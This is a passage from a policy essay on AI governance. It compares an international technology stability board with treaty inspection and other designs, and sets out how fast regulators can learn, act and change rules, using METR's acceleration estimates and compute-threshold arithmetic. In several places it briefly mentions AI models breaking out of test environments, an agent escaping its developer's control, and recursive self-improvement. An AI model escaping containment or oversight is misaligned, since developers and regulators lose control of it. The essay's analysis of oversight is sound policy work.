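B can serve three of the five countries. Banks in the other two have to stop payments or let them through unchecked. None of the regulators made a mistake, and none could have found the problem in its own files, but an analyst with all five reports would see it quickly. The reasoning is the same as in Crockett's example of banks that all sensibly cut their lending in a recession.

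A board without legal powers could still be useful here. It would tell the five regulators about the problem, and two of them could then ask their banks to choose a different backup, but the board could not decide which two. Each regulator would prefer the others to bear the cost of switching, and a body that works by consensus is slow to settle such disputes.

The FSB's method for scoring banks might carry over to AI models. A model's score could combine its share of business users, the number of critical services that rely on it and the time customers would need to switch to another. The scores would produce a list of models that are systemically important in the financial sense, which could differ a lot from the EU's list of models with systemic risk. A cheap, mediocre model inside half the world's hospital software would rank near the top of this list but might not appear on the EU's.

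Capability trends are the hardest thing for a board to monitor and possibly the most valuable. The EU's Scientific Panel can send an alert about one dangerous model, but a board could track a capability across developers. If closed models became able to break into one kind of industrial control system in March, and open models had usually caught up within nine months, power companies everywhere would have until about December to repair their systems. Such a forecast would require comparable test results from several countries.

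### A network, a compact or an inspectorate

A new board is only one way to do this work, and some of the alternatives already exist or are closer to agreement.

| | Would China take part? | Could it demand information? | State of play, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Stability Board | Undecided | Not if it copies the FSB | Canadian proposal |
| International network of AI institutes | Not a member | No | Operating since 2024 |
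| Manchester Compact | Yes, if the whole G20 agrees | No | British plan for 2027 |
| Inspection under a treaty | It would have to | Yes | Proposals by academics |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government AI institutes from countries including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, as well as the EU's AI Office. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name a year later. Members have run the same tests on the same models in several languages, partly to find out why two laboratories can get different scores. This work is slow, but a board could not compare national results without it. The network does not collect incident reports or study dependence on particular models, and its members mostly rely on developers' permission to see unreleased models.

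National supervisors could also cooperate directly, without creating a new institution. They could follow the model of supervisory colleges in banking, which are standing groups of officials from the countries where a large bank operates, led by the bank's home supervisor. A college for each frontier developer could share test methods, train staff together and agree on a single set of questions, so that the developer would not have to answer a different set from each country. However, a college needs a home supervisor, and the United States does not have one for AI companies.

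The AI Office could lead instead, at least for a while, because it has the strongest powers to demand information. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Canada or Britain could try to negotiate one now. The information would have gaps, because the EU would have collected it for its own purposes and about a company's duties in the EU market, but it would still be more than either country can compel today.

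Britain wants the G20 to agree to its plan, the Manchester Compact, during the British presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These are principles, and a G20 declaration is not binding, but the FSB also began as a few paragraphs in one. If the compact included a promise to disclose incidents, countries would need somewhere to send their reports, and Canada's board would be an obvious candidate. The two plans would then work as one system, though they could also end up competing for the attention of the same ministers.

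The stronger option is inspection under a treaty, as with nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors to check that a country is not diverting uranium to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of institutes. It would first harmonise national rules and eventually inspect data centres. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to join that the FSB model lacks. Chips are also relatively easy to track, because only one to three companies in the world can perform many of the steps in making them, whereas every controlled nuclear item has at least six manufacturers.

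Belfield concedes that the plan makes much less sense if developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computation, and that the nuclear system took decades to establish. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) also calls for an international agency soon, arguing that a few companies or powerful states should not decide how the technology develops. An inspectorate could catch a government that lied, whereas an FSB for AI would have to take its members' word. Very few governments are likely to accept an inspectorate at present for that same reason.

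### Could it work without Washington?

Most frontier developers are American, but in February 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The Logic reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, skipped a G7 meeting of technology ministers in Montreal in December 2025 and sent an undersecretary. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States could block the Manchester Compact. It will also chair the G7 in 2027.

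Other countries could start without it. A board made up of the 20 signatories and the rest of the EU would cover a large market, and developers that sell there have reasons to cooperate. The board could map quite well who depends on which models, because hospitals and banks know whose model they use. It would learn much less about what happens inside the laboratories, where the most worrying incidents of 2026 began.

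American officials do take part in international work on AI when it is technical enough. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee on supervisory cooperation and welcomed its AI practices in June, four months after Kratsios's remark. The US institute belonged to the international network when it changed its name. Even Trump has agreed to more than his UN speech suggests. The G7 Research Group counts 24 commitments on AI, 21 of them about risks, that G7 leaders made with his full support at their 2018 summit in Canada. The United States might therefore join a modest body that shared incident reports, though it would not join a global one that tested unreleased models. This is a good reason for Canada to propose Carney's version of the board first and leave Solomon's for later.

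China's position is almost the reverse. It says it wants international cooperation, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Canada's account of their 17 November meeting, Carney and Xi Jinping promised to work more closely on global AI governance, but the account mentions no mechanism. China also sought an APEC statement that paired safe AI with wider use in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). Many poorer countries also emphasize wider use. Participants at the Barbados summit asked for regional pools of computing power as well as for safety. A board that dealt only with the fears of rich countries might struggle to recruit other countries.

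Without China, the board could not monitor the developers of the best open models, which people everywhere can download. But the Americans, and probably others, would be reluctant to share anything sensitive if China were a member. The FSB shows that the two countries can belong to the same body, since the Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China have both been members throughout the trade disputes of the past decade. The comparison is limited, because neither country gains much from a banking collapse in the other, while each might hope to gain from being ahead in AI. Their interests are closest on accidents, such as an agent that escapes its developer's control, which might not stay in the country where it was built. At first, both may accept no more than a shared channel for warnings about such accidents, with no data on capabilities.

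Secrecy would be a problem even among allies, because details of a model's hacking ability are more dangerous to share than a bank's exposures. Rivals can learn that an ability is possible just from hearing that a model has reached it. Financial authorities have a partial answer in a data hub at the Bank for International Settlements, which has held confidential figures on the largest banks' exposures since 2013. Only authorities that contribute can see its reports. Members of an AI board could similarly report the type of incident, the model and the sector, but leave out the method. The board could then map incidents and dependence, but it couldn't follow capabilities closely. On capabilities, the objection seems to me largely correct. A board that included China and the United States would probably know less about the frontier than Britain's AI Security Institute does now.

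A technology board would also have no equivalent of the capital ratio, which bank supervisors in different countries calculate in roughly the same way. Bank supervisors had no agreed measure either when central banks set up a committee in Basel after the failure of Herstatt in 1974. The committee's work led to one, but it did not agree on its first capital standard until 1988. AI developers will not wait fourteen years for a standard, so a technology board would have to begin with things that officials can count, such as intrusions, hours of outage and the number of hospitals that depend on each model.

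## How quickly each design can learn, act and change its rules

In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market without any published rule on AI. California has a published rule and receives incident reports within 15 days, but it has no power to take a model off the market. A single speed ranking of the eight designs would hide such differences, so it helps to compare separately how quickly each one can learn, act and change its rules.

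The learning clock is the time from a change in a model until the regulator knows about it. The action clock is the time from then until the regulator can make the company act. The rule clock is the time the authorities need to change the general rule, so that it applies to the next company too.

| Design | Learning | Action | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (in force) | Report before release; serious incidents in 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Interim order if urgent, otherwise months | Months for the compute threshold; about nine months for the 2026 amendment |
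| State laws (California in force, New York and Illinois from 2027) | Report at release; incidents in 72 hours or 15 days | Months or years, through the courts | Months for New York's reporting rules; a new law for definitions |
| US federal review (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before release | Days or weeks, through export controls | Immediately, for the NSA's threshold |
| Industry standards body (proposed) | Up to 30 days before release, or at a yearly audit | No power at first | Quarterly for tests; up to 240 days for disputed rules on the SEC's timetable |
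| Continuous supervision (proposed) | Days | Days | Weeks for guidance; longer for formal rules |
| Registration and private regulators (proposed) | At registration, or from live monitoring | Minutes after a decision to suspend | Weeks for a private regulator's methods; months for the government's target |
| Existing regulators (Britain) | After a complaint, or if a developer shares its model | Weeks or months, within each regulator's field | Months for joint guidance; a new law for new powers |
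| International board (proposed) | After a member reports | No power | Years, if it resembles the FSB |

The table gives a rough estimate where no law or proposal sets a time. The proposals look quick partly because none has been put into practice yet.

Most of the learning times also hold only if the company itself has noticed the change. OpenAI took about two months to understand the unauthorised traffic its engineers saw in May 2026. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, when it scanned about 141,000 test transcripts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a company has reason to believe an incident has occurred, so it would not have shortened either delay.

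### An update four months after the last review

Suppose outside evaluators finish testing a model on 1 November and the developer puts it on sale. On 1 March the developer retrains it to work with industrial software and sends the update to every customer. The developer's own quick tests find nothing unusual. Three weeks later, one of the developer's researchers discovers that the updated model can take over a common type of pump controller without human help, though nobody has yet used it to attack a waterworks.

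Designs built around a release could easily miss an ability discovered afterwards. The White House framework and Hassabis's standards body both test models before release, so they may not test an update unless it counts as a new model. California requires a new report on a substantially modified model, but a report published on 1 March could not mention an ability that the developer discovered on 22 March. The discovery is probably not an incident under any of the three state laws, because the model has not done anything yet.

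A company that has signed the EU's code must update its model report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. A careful company would write to the AI Office in late March, while one that persuaded itself the finding was minor might wait until May. Under Google's proposal, the next yearly audit might not come until November.

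Examiners with daily access to the company would probably see the researcher's result within the week, and they might also have asked about the update in February. A private regulator that monitored live tasks could notice a customer's agent probing pump controllers, perhaps before the researcher did. Britain's AI Security Institute would rely on the developer to alert it, and an international board would rely on a member government.

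Once officials know, the US government could threaten export controls and might get the update withdrawn within days. Under Hadfield's register, officials could suspend the model, and law-abiding customers would stop using it almost at once. The Commission could consider an interim order, but it would need preliminary evidence that the company had broken the AI Act, and a company that had tested properly and reported promptly might not have broken it. British regulators could not withdraw the model, but they could tell water companies to disconnect the vulnerable controllers, which would also protect the companies against the next model with the same ability.

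The lasting remedy might be to require a new review of any update that gives a model important new skills or tools. A bank-style supervisor could send that instruction to five companies within weeks, if its law allowed it. Making the same change in California would probably take most of a year. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January.

The model's behaviour might even change without an update. Reed and colleagues discuss "runtime behavioural drift", in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it interacts with the world. They think oversight after the fact becomes ineffective for managing this risk. A rule about updates would not cover drift, so somebody would still have to monitor the model in use.

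### How much changes in four months

The best recent evidence on the pace of progress comes from inside one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a four-month gap between reviews contains as much progress as eight months did before:

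equivalent time at the earlier pace = 4 months × speed-up

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3, which would make the four months equivalent to about five months or a full year.

METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of an index of test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders cannot determine why the figures differ, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

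METR also guessed that AI's own contribution to research explained about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. A regulator that watched only training compute could therefore miss the acceleration.

Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models over time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures, but could not determine a precise rate.

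A high score on Epoch's index does not mean a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and found that measurement is also becoming harder.

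Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a more direct guide to how much time a regulator has to act. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

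How far open models lag depends on the ability. In hacking, the best open model is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Open models would have the pump-controller ability by about September or October if it followed that pattern, or in early May if it followed Kimi's lag at release. A regulator that got the update withdrawn in June would have gained about three or four months in the first case and nothing in the second.

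Even a model that lags behind the leading ones can do damage. Bogaart and her colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open model, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each.

### Ways to keep rules current

Legislators can write a broad principle and leave the details to guidance. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and legislators did not have to rewrite that duty when chatbots became agents. But a broad principle leaves room for dispute about whether someone complied, as a law telling motorists only to drive safely would after a crash. Coglianese and Crum note that a binding principle nobody can measure works much like liability, because a company finds out afterwards whether it complied. Cautious companies will therefore follow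 the guidance as closely as a rule, and the guidance can also go out of date.

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, under which a company must identify its risks, plan how to control them, carry out the plan, record what happens and revise the plan as it learns. Auditors or officials check that it does so. The regulator does not need to understand every model in advance, and the company can change its safeguards without waiting for a new rule.

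They think the alternatives fit general-purpose models badly. Detailed design rules would require officials to foresee uses that surprise even the developers. Performance standards work for a narrow task, but a restaurant might buy a model to take orders and then let it answer questions about life-threatening allergies. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and victims may struggle to prove which company caused the harm.

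The state laws and the EU's code already rely largely on companies' own plans, which could become mere paperwork. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may relax their efforts if officials stop paying attention, and there is some evidence of this from pollution control. In a 2007 study of American factories, Lori Bennear found that toxic releases fell by nearly 30% more in states that required pollution-prevention planning. The effect seemed to fade after about six years, and an AI company's plan could become outdated much sooner.

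A fixed schedule makes officials review a code even when nobody is complaining about it. The EU's code calls for a review at least every two years. On that schedule, a code written in December 2024, when OpenAI had just released o1, could have gone unchanged until December 2026. In that time, models went from answering questions to breaking out of test environments. Regulators therefore also need a way to make urgent changes between reviews.

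A law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it. In the Washington Examiner, Joseph Hoefer proposed a five-year expiry date for a compulsory AI standards body. Expiry works badly when legislators cannot agree on a replacement. The American law on export controls lapsed in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Legislators can also revise a law that has no expiry date, as Colorado did in 2026 when it rewrote its 2024 AI law.

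A capability-based trigger seems to suit a changing technology best because a duty begins when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, regardless of the date or the amount of compute. But somebody has to decide when the model has reached that point. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded twofold. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

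METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had criticised the previous report, from February, for relying on a staff survey that gave little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic was unusually open in letting outsiders check its work, but METR published its doubts about the July models in November, when the company already had newer ones.

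### The compute threshold as an example

The training-compute thresholds are an example of how quickly a precise rule can become outdated. Both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP seem to have been set relative to the leading models of late 2023, and neither came from an experiment showing where danger begins. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's threshold covered the best model at the time. The US executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26, which no known model had reached, so it applied only to the next generation. The three states kept that number after the order was revoked.

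The tenfold difference bought less time than it might appear. The computation used for the largest training runs had been growing about four or five times a year. At that rate, the time needed to grow tenfold is:

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years

By mid-2025, outside researchers had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations. xAI's Grok 3, released that February, was probably among the first above 10^26. The totals must be considerably higher now, but many developers no longer publish the figures needed for a reliable count. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk should be a better guide, because providers have to notify the Commission of such models. The number of these models will probably keep rising. Bogaart and her colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since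 2024.

Meanwhile, developers need less computation to reach a given ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the requirement had halved roughly every eight months. Three years contain four and a half such periods:

2 × 10^25 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 9 × 10^23 FLOP

On this estimate, a developer could match GPT-4 three years later with less than a tenth of the computation that triggers the EU's extra duties. A model like GPT-4 is no longer considered especially dangerous, but the same arithmetic will apply to the models of 2026. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models, and it eventually misses models trained with little computation that have abilities that once required an enormous training run.

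Raising the threshold would deal with the first problem but make the second worse. The Commission can propose a new threshold by delegated act, and Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold, so it could reasonably raise the threshold if it had enough staff to find such models. In California, only the legislature can change the definition, and SB 53 gives officials no power to designate a smaller model.

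Wang and colleagues would use technical measures like this sparingly, after weighing their risks and benefits against the alternatives. A compute threshold still seems useful for deciding which companies must answer questions, because they can work out their compute in advance, but it seems less useful for deciding which models are dangerous.

### What discretion buys and what it costs

The fastest times in the table mostly come from letting officials use their own judgement. The NSA's director can move a threshold without a consultation, and an examiner can ask for a change without waiting for a new rule. One drawback is that companies trying to comply can't plan around the NSA's secret benchmarks as they can around the EU's numerical threshold.

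Discretion also gives companies and politicians more decisions to influence. An official who can waive a requirement will hear from the five developers far more often than from the public, and a president could use the same freedom to punish a company that criticised him. A fixed rule limits both dangers, although the companies can still lobby over its content.

One compromise is to let officials act quickly but only for a short time. The FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order of up to 45 days, and under ARI's plan an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Officials would then have to justify a longer stop with evidence, and could change the general rule more slowly, with public comment. I find this more convincing than giving one official wide power over both individual cases and the general rule.

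Supervisors with discretion can still act slowly. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of freedom to act and a good deal of information, but they waited.

### Slowing development instead

All these measures take the pace of development as given, but governments or companies could also slow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates may be wrong or that a bottleneck may slow progress. He also points out that governments could stop the laboratories, or the laboratories could choose to stop.

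Several people who run those laboratories share some of this concern. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must slow its improvement of frontier capabilities, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. However, as Rosenbacke and colleagues explain, each company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. Companies' financial commitments add to the pressure to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

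Rosenbacke and colleagues do not ask anyone to slow down directly. They would have each developer publish how long a new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also state in advance which checks it must finish before the next important step. If it releases a model every two months and a single team needs three months to check each one, the backlog after a year is:

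12 ÷ 2 − 12 ÷ 3 = 2 models

Rosenbacke and colleagues call unfinished checks of this kind "review debt". The developer could hire a second team, if it could find enough qualified people, or wait. They admit that companies would have reason to manipulate both figures, for instance by recording the start of building later than it happened, and that a quick check can be better than a long one. But a published rule, unlike a general call for caution, would let outsiders see when a company had broken its commitment.

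The strongest reason to slow AI development is that it gives regulators more time to learn, act and change their rules, even if they cannot predict which dangerous ability will come next. Slowing down would also delay benefits, including better tools for defending computer networks. If only the developers of closed models paused, the best open model could catch up in about three months, judging by Raschka's figure for December, provided its developers kept up their pace.

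A binding slowdown would still need a fast regulator, because somebody would have to find and stop any secret training run. Rivals have accepted inspections before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But missiles are easier to recognise than a forbidden training run in a data centre that also does ordinary work.
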